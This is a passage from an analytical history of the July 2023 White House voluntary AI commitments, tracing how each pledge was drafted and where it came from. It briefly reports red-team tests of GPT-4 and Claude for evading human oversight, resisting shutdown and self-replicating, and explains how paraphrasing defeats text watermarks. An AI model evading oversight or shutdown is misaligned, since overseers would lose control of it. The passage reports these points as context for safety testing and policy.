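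According to Bloomberg Government, European leaders had also recognised that companies would need to make voluntary commitments until their AI act came into force. This is some of the best support for the administration's reasoning, because it shows that even governments close to a binding law saw a need for interim commitments, although the Europeans could point to the law that would follow.

### Whether the pledges bought time

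Biden signed the order 101 days after the announcement. He had promised executive action "in the weeks ahead", so the White House may have hoped to finish sooner. The order's deadlines ranged from 90 to 365 days, with the safety and security tasks due first, an official told reporters in a briefing that Boak and O'Brien covered. The earliest of those tasks were due in late January 2024, about six months after the pledges, which was a meaningful head start in a field where OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 within four months of each other.

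The pledges about particular models covered only future, more powerful systems, so on 21 July they changed nothing for people already using ChatGPT or its rivals. Companies could start at once on other promises, such as research into risks to society. Bloomberg Government reported that the package formalised and expanded some measures that major AI firms were already taking, and that companies had to report risks such as bias and inappropriate use but did not have to eliminate them.

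In September, eight new companies accepted the same eight pledges, which had not been updated for new technology, instead of Zients's "next round of commitments". The White House described the pledges in almost the same words as in July. One of the few changes made the language milder, with the fact sheet's reference to the "insidiousness and prevalence" of harms such as bias becoming their "potential magnitude and prevalence". Less than two months had passed, so this may be weak evidence of whether the plan could have worked.

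The pledges served as a bridge to the executive order, which added a legal duty to report but lasted less than fifteen months. Congress passed no comprehensive AI law to replace them, so pledges meant to be temporary had no definite end. This was foreseeable, since Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* noted at the time that American legislators were still gathering information and were "not close to enacting a national AI law".

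### Whether pledges delay law

Most critics in July 2023 said the pledges were insufficient. Caitriona Fitzgerald, deputy director of EPIC, said that voluntary commitments "are not enough when it comes to Big Tech" and called on Congress and regulators to set enforceable rules. Nicole Gill, executive director of the advocacy group Accountable Tech, praised the administration for bringing the companies together but called the safeguards "no substitute for comprehensive executive and legislative action" (*Statement on Big Tech Companies’ Commitment to Voluntary AI Safeguards*, 2023). James Steyer, head of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, told O'Brien and Miller that many technology companies do not "walk the walk" after a voluntary pledge.

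Lawyers at Morrison Foerster suggested that the pledges could make a law less likely, a separate and more serious charge that none of the campaigners had made. They wrote that the commitments might guide future regulation that the industry would support, or "perhaps forestall regulation", because Congress would feel less need to hurry if companies were "falling in line on their own". On this view, a pledge can do harm even if the companies keep it, because it removes the urgency that gets difficult bills passed.

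Officials said they were pursuing both voluntary pledges and binding rules. Biden said on 21 July that managing the risks would require "some new laws, regulations, and oversight", and Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, said he would build on the pledges. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre, the Washington research institute's executive vice president, called the pledges a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation.

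Brandie Nonnecke, director of a technology policy centre at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the fullest defence of the commitments in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (2023). She wrote that in a country where party politics often blocks AI legislation, they "may well be the strongest possible steps". She argued that the companies' tests and reports would give the Federal Trade Commission evidence to use against them. She also thought voluntary promises could avoid the lawsuits a mandate would attract. In *Washington Post v. McManus*, a court had struck down a Maryland law that made online platforms publish information about political advertisements, because it compelled their speech. A law forcing AI companies to open their data and models to the public might meet the same objection.

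Nonnecke's support came with reservations. A few days earlier, she had told Tech Brew (2023) that the "elephant in the room" was America's continued reliance on voluntary measures while Europe was about to pass a comprehensive law. This view of what the United States ought to have is compatible with her other statement, which concerned what it could get that summer.

Her claim about what was possible is partly right. Biden could not have imposed licences or required approval before release. But the Defense Production Act was as available in July as in October, so he could have tried to compel safety reports earlier if the order had been ready. He may also have had other tools. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) surveyed powers the government could use without new legislation and described some as "shovel-ready", while others would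 first need new regulations or other agency action. So something stronger than pledges was legally possible in the summer of 2023, though courts might have rejected it and officials had not finished preparing it.

The charge of delay is harder to judge, because nobody can know what Congress would have done without the pledges. Officials kept working on the executive order and Biden signed it within months, which gives the charge little support. The privacy bill also counts against it. Congress had failed to pass that bill a year before the pledges, despite nearly unanimous committee support, so the pledges are not needed to explain its later inaction.

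Still, voluntary measures could plausibly prevent mandatory ones, and some supporters of voluntary measures have said so. When Ball and Frazier proposed voluntary government testing of new models in 2026, they gave AI companies a practical reason to take part, which was that a voluntary framework was "the one most likely to keep a mandatory one off the table".

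## How the text was drafted between May and July 2023

Once officials had decided on voluntary pledges, they needed wording that competing companies would all accept. The public knows about the drafting from Politico Magazine's reporting on Reed, what officials told reporters in June, and later interviews with people who had a stake in the result. These accounts agree on the order of events, but none traces a sentence from first draft to final text.

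### The companies' ideas and the first document

According to Politico Magazine, the drafting started from the companies' suggestions, which officials wanted within a month of the May meeting. Reed's office then worked with the companies to assemble a document of what they might accept.

Officials who start with what companies offer learn quickly where agreement is possible, but an idea that every company dislikes may never be drafted. If officials start with a finished text instead, companies have to object to whatever they dislike and give reasons. Neuberger's request for openness about training data may have been left out for this reason, though no source shows whether it was ever in a draft. Watermarking did stay in, so the document was more than a collection of the companies' suggestions.

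Boak (2023), in *Biden is calling in all the AI bigwigs*, reported for the Associated Press that senior officials met about AI two to three times a week, in addition to the daily work of federal agencies. According to Diamond, Biden's closest advisers also regularly discussed AI at their Saturday strategy sessions.

If that pace held from 4 May to 21 July, senior officials met between 22 and 33 times. But they had much more than the pledges to discuss. Diamond described work on misinformation, cybersecurity, economic change and equity, along with an inventory of existing regulations that could apply to AI and preparations for executive orders. The number of meetings is good evidence that AI had senior officials' attention, but it is not a reliable measure of how long anyone spent on the text. Less senior officials presumably exchanged wording with the companies' lawyers and policy staff,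 but no source names the people involved on either side.

By 20 June the White House was openly saying that it wanted commitments from companies. That day, Boak wrote that the administration "wants" them, and an official quoted in The Hill's *Biden meets with AI experts on managing risks* (2023) said it was working to secure them. The official who spoke to Diamond went furthest, saying that companies like Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would probably announce commitments "crafted in coordination with the White House" by the following month. Since this official named companies and gave a month, the draft was probably fairly advanced by then.

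The next day, the White House press release *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers* (2023) listed "securing independent commitments from leading AI developers" among the administration's achievements. This probably referred to the public test at DEF CON, which companies had agreed to in May, rather than the July commitments.

Officials' early descriptions of the package also differ from the final text. On 9 June, Bloomberg Law's headline called the coming pledges "privacy commitments", and Diamond's official spoke of "privacy and safety commitments". In the final July text, privacy was mainly a subject for research under the seventh pledge. Privacy may have become less prominent during the drafting, or officials may have used a familiar word for an unfinished package.

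Diamond's official also said the government would use "appropriate methods" to make sure companies kept their promises, but the July announcement contained no terms on enforcement. Officials may have tried to include some and failed, or Diamond's official may have meant only existing consumer protection law. We can't tell which without a draft from June.

### Reed and the California privacy law

Reed had worked in a similar way before. Politico Magazine traces his method back to the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which lets consumers learn which companies receive their information and have it deleted. Reed was then a strategist for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises parents and companies on suitable content for children.

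Insurance Journal's *Top Biden Tech Advisor Is Critic of Internet Firms* (2020), a Reuters report from shortly after Biden's election, describes how the law came about. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, was behind a ballot initiative, a proposed law that Californians would vote on directly, and technology companies united against it. Mactaggart said Reed helped separate Apple from the others by drafting language it could accept. The initiative then became a more credible threat, and the rest of the industry came to negotiate. Bob Hertzberg, the majority leader of the state senate, drafted a last-minute bill that kept most of the initiative's force but gave large companies a chance to soften it in later years. He described Reed as the core of the group that worked on the bill.

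Mactaggart thought Reed was useful because he wanted a result and would not walk away from an imperfect one. Reed showed the same temperament in 2023, when his office built a document around what companies might accept. But in California, a company that refused to negotiate risked a binding, voter-approved law that it had done nothing to shape. In 2023, it risked embarrassment, a less friendly White House and an executive order with limited power over private firms. Reed could draft the text in Washington as he had in California, but he had no ballot initiative to put pressure on companies. There is also no public evidence that one company accepted the text early and drew in the others, as Apple had done in California.

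Reed asked companies what they could accept, probably because he had concluded that he could not get more. He was not acting out of sympathy for the industry. In 2020 he and James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, published a chapter attacking Section 230, the federal law that protects internet companies from lawsuits over what their users post. They wrote that companies whose algorithms promote harmful content should help repair the harm.

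Later accounts of Reed's importance should be read with some caution. Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* (2025) credited him with leading the government-wide effort that produced the commitments, but the nonprofit was announcing that it had just hired him. He has since been chosen to lead its Youth AI Safety Institute. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* reports that the institute's funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Common Sense Media has nevertheless rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Claude "moderate risk". Still, Reed's reputation and his institute's funding are now both connected to the companies he negotiated with. The Reuters report on California is more useful as evidence of his method because it came out before Common Sense Media hired him.

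### Buchanan's part

Buchanan took over as special adviser in June, so he held the post for at most about seven weeks before the announcement. Zients was already talking publicly about the commitments by 9 June. Buchanan had worked at the White House since 2021 and may have contributed earlier from the National Security Council, but his public accounts do not make clear whether he did.

He gave one of those accounts in a June 2024 interview with the Washington AI Network (2024). He began by saying that nuclear power and space travel had started with the government, whereas private companies had developed modern AI, which raised the question of how the two should deal with each other. The commitments were an early answer to that question. About the drafting, he said only that officials "worked with" the companies.

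Six months later, at CSIS, Buchanan said that officials had often understood earlier technologies well because the government had paid for them, and that this funding had also given officials the power to shape those technologies. He said they had much less understanding of AI and much less power to shape it. This probably affected the drafting. An official who wants a promise about protecting model weights needs to know how companies store them and who has access. The companies are the best source of that information, but they also have a stake in what the promise says. When asked in the June interview whether companies told him everything, Buchanan said he was sure no company tells the government everything.

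His emphasis changed between the two interviews. In June 2024 he spoke about holding companies accountable and about the president's and vice president's initiative. In December, six weeks before Trump took office, he repeatedly described the administration's approach as non-regulatory. He said the G7 code of conduct for AI developers built heavily on the commitments, and that officials had used "the input from our industry" as the basis for an international agreement.

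Both descriptions can be accurate, because officials can start a process and companies can supply much of its content. But each suited the occasion on which it was given, and neither is detailed enough to show who wrote what. Buchanan did not mention any clause that changed, any proposal that failed or any company that resisted.

### From four companies to seven

No source explains why or when officials added Amazon, Inflection and Meta to the four companies from the May meeting. On 20 June, Diamond's official named only Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and only as examples. A White House official gave reporters all seven names on 20 July, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. Amazon, Inflection and Meta may have joined the talks at any point before then.

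The common reason may be that all three were building their own large generative models. It cannot be size, because Inflection was a start-up.

The list of seven companies that had agreed to the DEF CON test gives this explanation some support. The four from the May meeting were also among the July seven, but Hugging Face, Nvidia and Stability AI were not. Hugging Face was best known for hosting others' models, Nvidia for its chips and Stability AI for image generators. Officials seem to have replaced them with companies closer to the frontier of language models, though this is an inference from the two lists and no one involved has said so.

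The companies' own interest may also have mattered. Meta had been left out of the May meeting and had an obvious reason to want a place at the next one. In a statement to FedScoop, Clegg welcomed a "White House-led process" and said Meta was pleased to make the commitments "alongside others in the sector". His wording suggests that Meta joined an effort already under way, but a company that had been involved from early on and preferred to credit the White House could have said the same.

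The newcomers could have made the text stronger or weaker. Meta gave outsiders access to the weights of its Llama models, which OpenAI did not do with GPT-4, so a promise to keep all weights secret would have been much harder for Meta to accept. The third pledge covers only unreleased weights, but that wording may have been there from the beginning, and nobody has published a version from before Meta joined.

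Buchanan said that Elon Musk, who by then ran the AI company xAI, had also come to the White House to discuss risks and benefits, and that officials talked to him as they did to the other companies. Buchanan did not say when. xAI was not one of the seven companies that signed.

### The experts in San Francisco

On 20 June, with the announcement expected within weeks, Biden met eight people from universities and advocacy groups at the Fairmont hotel in San Francisco. Prabhakar came with him, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California sat beside him. Press reports that the White House collected, together with The Hill's, name seven of the guests:

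- Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI
- Jennifer Doudna, a chemistry professor at the University of California, Berkeley
- Oren Etzioni, former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit
- Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology
- Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI
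- Rob Reich, a professor of political science at Stanford
- James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media

The White House wanted guests with a mixture of views. An official told The Hill that some had been outspoken about jobs, children, bias and the dangers of unregulated AI, while others understood its benefits for education and medicine. Harris had worked at Google as a product manager and design ethicist before helping to found the Center for Humane Technology, which criticises the way technology companies compete for people's attention. Steyer was also a well-known critic of the industry, but he had a connection to the White House through Reed, with whom he had worked for years and written the chapter on Section 230.

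Only Biden's opening remarks at the meeting were public. He said he had "a lot to learn" and repeated that companies should make sure AI systems are safe before release (*Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He listed his administration's earlier measures on AI but did not mention the commitments. Reich told the San Francisco Chronicle afterwards that Biden had been "very engaged" and had asked good questions.

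None of these reports shows that the guests saw a draft or could ask for changes. Biden may have passed on what he heard, and Prabhakar also attended the meeting. Several of the guests' concerns, including bias, appear in the July text. But bias was already central to the *Blueprint* in 2022, so its inclusion is weak evidence that the meeting influenced the pledges. After the announcement, Steyer complained that many technology companies do not keep voluntary pledges, which suggests he did not feel he had helped write these.

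The companies had other access during the same trip. Biden was also raising money for his re-election campaign, and Boak reported that one of the previous day's fundraisers had a host from Microsoft. This was Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer and executive vice president for AI. There is no evidence that Biden and Scott discussed the commitments, and donors commonly host such events. But Microsoft was negotiating with Biden's staff at the time, while the advocates who met Biden at the Fairmont had no comparable role in the drafting.

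Biden had also discussed AI with his council of science and technology advisers earlier in the year, before the May meeting with the chief executives.

### Obama's conversations with companies

Barack Obama's role became public only in November 2023, days after Biden signed the executive order. Both men's offices confirmed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months* (2023). Obama had noticed the advances in AI in 2022 and raised them with Biden, who urged him to consult with the administration. The two spoke by phone in June 2023 and discussed AI again over lunch later that month. At Biden's request, Obama then joined several conversations with Zients, Reed and Sullivan.

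Landers and Barr (2023), in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, reported for ABC News, citing an Obama aide, that Obama also met industry leaders and pressed them on bias and discrimination as well as national security. The Washington Examiner wrote that he played a key role in implementing the agreement under which companies would test new models before release. On his aides' account, he helped prepare companies to accept outside testing, which became part of the first pledge.

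A former president could plausibly do this well, because he could speak frankly to a chief executive without committing the government to anything, and a refusal would not embarrass anyone. The first pledge also fits what his aides describe, since it covers both national security and discrimination.

If Obama began working with Biden's staff in June, he is more likely to have helped win acceptance for outside testing than to have thought of it. By then the companies had probably sent in their first ideas, and the administration had been promoting red-teaming since early May. The accounts of his role come from aides who were sharing credit for a new executive order, and no company has publicly confirmed that a conversation with Obama changed its position. Zients told ABC News that Obama's advice had been "critical", but was speaking about the administration's whole AI strategy.

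### One month, 78 days and "months" of lobbying

Officials reportedly gave the companies a month to come up with ideas, so the fact that the announcement came 78 days after the May meeting does not mean that anyone missed a deadline. On 9 June, the press reported Zients's remark that work was under way. Officials then had six weeks to turn the ideas into a text, bring in any companies that had not yet joined, consult foreign governments and get everyone's approval.

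By 20 June, at least one official expected the announcement in July. Investopedia cited another official who said the White House could act as soon as that week, though this may have referred to some other measure.

Seventy-eight days was quick for a text that seven companies and several White House offices had to approve. The content probably helped, since major AI firms were already taking some of the measures, and a company can approve a description of its existing practice faster than a new obligation. However, the White House official who briefed reporters on 20 July said the commitments would change the status quo in some cases. FedScoop's report of the call does not identify those cases.

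Bloomberg Government described the commitments as the product of "months of behind-the-scenes lobbying". "Months" is about right, since the talks lasted two and a half months from the May meeting and nearly three from Neuberger's conversations in San Francisco. The article doesn't make clear who was lobbying whom. Companies usually lobby governments, but the next sentence is about Biden and Harris warning executives of their responsibilities, which suggests that the White House was pressing the companies. The phrase is a reporter's summary, and the article gives no example of a request that a company made or an official refused. The article also says that many of the executives at the July event had been at the May meeting, but only Amodei attended both.

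Zients's comments on the day of the announcement suggest that some practical questions were still open. In his interview with Axios (2023), he asked how rigorous the companies' security protocols were and how fast they would put watermarking in place. The announced text included no number or date on either point.

### The records that could settle the matter

No draft showing how the wording changed appears to be public, nor do the ideas the companies sent in, their comments on the document or any minutes of the staff meetings. The available evidence consists of finished documents, attendance lists, transcripts of public remarks and interviews.

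The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, but it does not cover the office that ran the talks. In *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980), the Supreme Court found that the act excludes the president's immediate staff, and therefore the Office of the Chief of Staff, where Zients, Reed and Buchanan worked. A federal appeals court reached the same conclusion about the National Security Council in 1996, so the act does not cover Neuberger's files either.

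OSTP, the Office of Management and Budget and the Commerce Department answer public records requests. If their staff received drafts or wrote to the companies, the agencies may have copies. They can still withhold confidential business information and some internal deliberations, and nobody outside the government knows how much of the text they handled.

Lobbying reports and White House visitor logs could also help with the timing. Companies that lobby federal officials have to report each quarter on their spending, the subjects they raised and the bodies they contacted, and the Biden White House published visitor logs. These records could show that a company lobbied the White House on AI in the second quarter of 2023, or that one of its employees visited Reed's office in June. They would not show what the visitor asked for, and the logs leave out phone and video calls.

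The main files fall under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which makes a president's official records public property and transfers them to the National Archives when he leaves office. The public can request Biden's records from 20 January 2030, five years after he left office. A departing president can keep certain categories closed for up to twelve years, which for Biden would be until January 2037. One category is confidential advice among the president and his advisers, which could include much of what Zients, Reed and Buchanan wrote to one another. A company's letter to the White House is not advice of that kind, so it might become available sooner unless it contains trade secrets or confidential commercial information. Archivists have to review requested files before releasing them, which often takes years.

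Congressional committees and courts can obtain presidential records earlier in some circumstances. The companies have their own copies of what they sent and received, and neither act stops them from publishing those copies now.

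## Where each of the eight pledges came from

Since nobody has published the drafts, the best way to look for the origins of the pledges is to compare them with what companies and officials had already proposed or done. A match shows that an idea was available before July 2023, but not who wrote the clause or even whether the drafters had read the earlier document.

Shared wording is weak evidence of where a pledge came from when the wording is common. The unnamed official who described Neuberger's talks in San Francisco told FedScoop that training a model on bad data was a case of "garbage in, garbage out". Senator Richard Blumenthal used the same phrase about AI at a hearing on 16 May. Programmers have used it for decades, so the match is no sign that one had briefed the other. "Red-teaming" and "best practices" were almost as common in AI policy by then. A match is stronger evidence when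 it involves an unusual combination of ideas, or when a company said it was writing for the White House.

Most of the company papers came out after the meeting of 4 May, so a company may have been repeating in public what officials had asked of it in private. The companies also read one another's work. Microsoft's paper quotes a recommendation that Google had published six days earlier and mentions forthcoming contributions from OpenAI.

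### What the companies published in May and June

*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records the Senate hearing at which Altman testified on 16 May. Blumenthal, who chaired it, said in his opening remarks that companies should have to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. He added that the industry did not have to wait for Congress. Minutes later, Altman testified that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before release, with outside red-teamers and tests for dangerous capabilities. He suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for models above a capability threshold.

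Google published *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence* three days later, and its president of global affairs announced it in *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress* (Walker, 2023). The agenda recommended a Global Forum on AI, modelled on the body through which internet companies coordinate against terrorist material. The forum would develop shared practices for red-teaming, bounties on bugs and bias, and watermarking. This recommendation overlaps with four of the eight pledges.

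The most useful document is Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), dated 25 May. Microsoft wrote that its plan responded in part to the White House's recent "call for commitments from AI companies". The company therefore understood, three weeks after the May meeting, that officials wanted commitments. The press reported Zients's remark about them two weeks later. Microsoft's statement is the best support for Politico Magazine's account that officials asked the companies for ideas within a month, although Microsoft did not mention a deadline.

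Microsoft addressed several of its offers directly to the White House. It offered to apply the NIST framework to all its AI services and to have experts independent of the product team red-team any high-risk system before deployment. It would publish a yearly report on how it manages AI, tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and explain what that system can and cannot do. It would also support a national registry of high-risk systems.

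In June, Anthropic and OpenAI submitted comments to a different office, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). In its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), NTIA had asked how outsiders could get reliable evidence that AI systems are safe, legal and effective, whether through self-regulation or law. NTIA did not run the talks on the pledges, so these comments are not the ideas that the companies sent to Reed's office. They are the closest public substitute because the companies wrote them in the same weeks.

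OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), submitted on 12 June, identified a role for voluntary commitments on testing before release, content provenance, and trust and safety, all of which are in the July text. But Zients had already spoken publicly about the commitments by then, so OpenAI may have been describing the talks rather than proposing anything new.

Some of the ideas came from research that company staff and outsiders did together, so the companies' ideas can't be cleanly separated from those of outside researchers. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Shevlane and colleagues, proposed that developers test models for dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks, help with acquiring weapons, and the ability to spread copies of themselves. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, listed the paper among its researchers' work in its comment to NTIA.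 Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic also co-wrote it, among them Jack Clark, an Anthropic cofounder. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, followed in early July. Academics wrote it with staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It called for safety standards and registration for the most capable models, and discussed licensing.

### The earliest matches

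The table gives an early clear match for each pledge on each side. "Government" here means the US government.

| Pledge | Early company match | Early government match | Did signatories already do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | OpenAI's tests of its image generator DALL-E 2, 2022 | *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, October 2022 | Yes, at least OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft |
| 2. Sharing information | Google's proposed forum, 19 May 2023 | Neuberger's request, late April 2023 | In part |
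| 3. Protecting model weights | Microsoft's remarks on weights, 25 May 2023 | White House fact sheet on protecting models and networks, 4 May 2023 | Probably, since weights are valuable trade secrets |
| 4. Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | OpenAI's bug bounty, April 2023 | The planned DEF CON test, 4 May 2023 | Yes for ordinary software flaws, rarely for a model's behaviour |
| 5. Marking AI-made content | C2PA, an industry standard for recording where media come from, 2021 | Neuberger's request, late April 2023 | Only beginning |
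| 6. Public reports | Model cards, proposed by Google researchers and others in 2019 | *Blueprint*, October 2022 | Yes, at least OpenAI, though not in a common format |
| 7. Research on risks to society | Microsoft's committee on responsible AI, by 2018 | *Blueprint*, October 2022 | Yes |
| 8. AI for major social problems | Microsoft's AI for Earth programme, 2017 | National AI Research Institutes, from 2020 | Yes, in general terms |

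Companies had acted on most of these subjects before the government did, but they may not have been the ones who proposed including them in the text. Officials who wanted quick agreement had good reason to ask all the firms to do what the better ones were already doing.

**Red-teaming.** The pledge on testing seems to combine two traditions. The *Blueprint* had called for testing before deployment and for independent evaluation, mainly because of harms such as discrimination. The pledge includes bias but adds weapons, hacking, the use of tools and self-replication, which are closer to the risks discussed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. Some of this testing had already been done. Microsoft reported that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested GPT-4 and Claude for abilities such as evading human oversight and becoming hard to shut down, and had concluded that neither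 model was capable enough to do these things.

The item on biological weapons was missing from officials' lists of risks in early May, and may have come from the companies or researchers close to them. But the government was already working on biosecurity, and two senators had proposed a bill on whether advanced AI could help someone develop bioweapons, as Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for GovAI.

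**Sharing information.** Google's forum is the closest match for any of the pledges. In the July text, companies agreed to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" to develop shared standards, including future ones on red-teaming. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum for that kind of work.

The companies had their own reason to want this pledge, because antitrust law forbids certain agreements between rivals and might apply if they met to agree on how to test and release products. Google had asked for "competition safe harbors" for joint safety research, and Anthropic asked regulators in its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) to explain what kinds of cooperation were legal. A White House pledge could not change antitrust law, but Ee and O'Brien thought White House endorsement might ease such worries. Neuberger had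 also wanted companies to share what they learned, so both sides asked for much the same thing.

**Protecting model weights.** After the 4 May meeting, the White House held another on cybersecurity threats and best practices "at the companies' request", according to its July fact sheet. Nobody has published what officials and companies discussed there, but the pledge on weights may well have taken shape at that meeting. Microsoft's paper came closest to the subject in public, calling weights the "crown jewels" of highly capable models and warning that moving them across borders was trivial.

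In March 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, which the company had meant to share only with approved researchers. The pledge mentions the risk of "unsanctioned release", which describes that leak well.

The comparison cannot show which side wanted this pledge more, because neither had a reason to resist it. A New York Times report, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, pointed out that companies would want to protect their intellectual property anyway.

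**Rewarding outsiders who find flaws.** OpenAI had opened a bug bounty in April, but it did not pay for prompts that made a model say something harmful. The July pledge is broader and covers "unsafe behaviors" as well as ordinary security holes. Google's suggestion of bounties for bias is closer to the pledge, as is the DEF CON test, which was designed to elicit unsafe behavior from chatbots. Twitter, which was not among the seven signatories, had run a bias bounty at the same convention in 2021.

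**Public reports.** In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, and colleagues proposed a standard report called a "model card", a short document covering what a model is for, how well it performs and where people should not use it. By June 2023 OpenAI had published two longer "system cards", for DALL-E 2 and GPT-4, and Anthropic had promised model cards for all its future models.

The wording of the pledge also resembles Google's May proposal that high-risk systems come with documentation of their intended use, known inappropriate uses and known risks. The pledge calls for reports to cover "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". Model cards already separated the two kinds of use, however, so the phrase may not have come from Google.

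The pledge on red-teaming refers to the companies' "transparency reports (described below)", but the pledge that describes them calls them only "reports". Microsoft had offered the White House an annual "transparency report" in May. That report was to cover the whole company, whereas in July the companies pledged one for each significant new model. The inconsistent wording suggests that the drafters may have combined passages from different versions or authors, though it doesn't show which ones.

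**Research and social problems.** The last two pledges are too general to trace. The pledge to research bias and privacy matches two of the *Blueprint*'s five principles, but it also describes work that the larger companies had done for years. In the pledge on social problems, everyone involved had reason to want cancer and climate change as examples. Altman told the Senate that AI might one day help with climate change and curing cancer, Google wrote about disease and climate change, and Biden had relaunched the government's Cancer Moonshot in 2022.

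Experts told the New York Times that the companies were already doing most of what they promised. According to *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, most of the pledges were fairly easy to fulfil, except watermarking. These judgments fit OpenAI and Microsoft better than the seven companies as a group. OpenAI had published detailed accounts of its tests, and Microsoft reported nearly 350 employees working on responsible AI and about 600 reviews of sensitive uses since 2019. Much less is known about what Inflection, then about a year old, was doing.

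### How watermarking narrowed to sound and pictures

Watermarking is the easiest pledge to trace because it followed a government request and its final text is narrower than that request.

Neuberger's request in late April concerned "watermarking content you generate", in the words of the official who spoke to FedScoop, and was not limited to pictures. Lynne Parker's public proposal explicitly covered text, photos and video.

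The companies' answers were mostly about other media. Google wrote about watermarking, metadata and other techniques against disinformation, but did not say which kinds of content it meant. Microsoft announced a service that would mark images and video from its products Designer and Bing Image Creator. Microsoft's examples of what the public should be able to recognise were video and audio.

Microsoft's service used the C2PA standard, in which the software that makes an image writes a record of its origin into the file and signs the record with a cryptographic key. Anyone can then check the signature, and the check fails if the record has been changed. But a screenshot produces a new file without the record. Developers can also hide a signal in the pixels themselves, which is harder to remove.

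Text has no pixels in which to hide a mark, and any label is lost when someone copies a paragraph out of a chatbot, so the mark has to be in the choice of words. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word from a set of likely candidates. In one method, a secret key sorts the vocabulary into two halves before each choice, and the model slightly favours words from one half. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can detect the mark by counting the favoured words.

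A 200-word passage of ordinary writing should contain about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. A passage with 140 is 5.7 standard deviations above the average. Chance would produce that less than once in ten million passages, so the model almost certainly wrote it.

The method fails on short texts. A 20-word post with the same share of favoured words has 14 instead of the expected 10, and ordinary writing reaches 14 or more about one time in 17. Paraphrasing also defeats it, because each replaced word is equally likely to come from either half.

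Anthropic told NTIA in June that it was researching watermarking and was open to using it, but thought malicious actors could defeat broad schemes fairly easily. It also worried that people could trick a model into producing harmful text that carried a certificate of origin. It did not consider watermarking reliable enough on its own, and thought the uses of text watermarks needed more work.

Six weeks later, the pledge covered "audio or visual content" and did not mention text. The drafters also limited it to systems that a company introduces after developing its watermark. They excluded content that people can readily tell from reality, and content designed to be recognisable as AI-made, such as the default voice of an AI assistant. But the companies also promised tools for checking whether their own systems had made a piece of content, which went further than Neuberger's reported request.

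The White House fact sheet was broader than the commitment itself. It said users would know "when content is AI generated", with no exception for writing. Ee and O'Brien noticed the difference and could not tell whether technical or political obstacles explained it. They pointed out that the companies' promise did not cover disinformation campaigns that use AI-written text, although disinformation was the reason for Neuberger's request.

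The technical difficulty is enough to explain why the watermarking pledge left out text. In July 2023, companies did not know how to mark all their text reliably. But the limit also suited some companies much more than others. Anthropic's Claude and Inflection's Pi mainly produced text, so the pledge required little of either company. The exception for assistants' voices was convenient for Amazon and Google, which both had voice assistants. Anthropic's comment shows that at least one signatory had doubts about marking text before the pledge's wording was final. There is no evidence that Anthropic or anyone else asked officials to exclude text.

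### What the companies proposed and the pledges omit

Companies had publicly supported much stronger measures than those they accepted in July. The best known is licensing, which would require developers to get the government's permission to build or release a very powerful model. Altman suggested it to the Senate. Microsoft endorsed it and wanted a new regulator to run it. OpenAI compared such licences with those required in air travel, drug manufacturing and banking.

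Microsoft's proposal was the most detailed. A licence would require advance notice of large training runs, broad risk assessments and extensive testing before release. Data centres that trained or ran the models would need licences as well. Cloud providers would have to know who their customers were, as banks do under anti-money-laundering rules. Systems controlling electricity grids or water supplies would need "safety brakes" that let people shut them down.

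Anthropic wanted developers to register large training runs confidentially with their governments before starting them. It also supported independent auditors and a legal requirement for outside red-teaming before advanced models were released. Google preferred that existing regulators apply and update the rules for their own sectors, and did not ask for licences. It did propose risk assessments for high-risk systems and penalties for breaking the rules.

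The omission of licensing from the July text is weak evidence of what either side wanted, because a company cannot license itself and Biden could not create a licensing system without Congress. The same applies to the omission of new regulators, penalties and legal protection for joint research. On the day of the announcement, Microsoft still supported customer checks and a national registry, Bloomberg Government reported.

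Other omissions are more revealing, because the companies could have promised these things themselves:

- **Stopping a release.** Anthropic proposed that if a model exceeded a set level of risk and its safeguards were inadequate, the developer should halt deployment and tell regulators. Under the pledges, companies test their models but do not promise to act on the results in any particular way, as Ee and O'Brien pointed out.
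- **Notice of training runs.** Companies could have told the government voluntarily before training a very large model. Biden's October order later made them report such plans.
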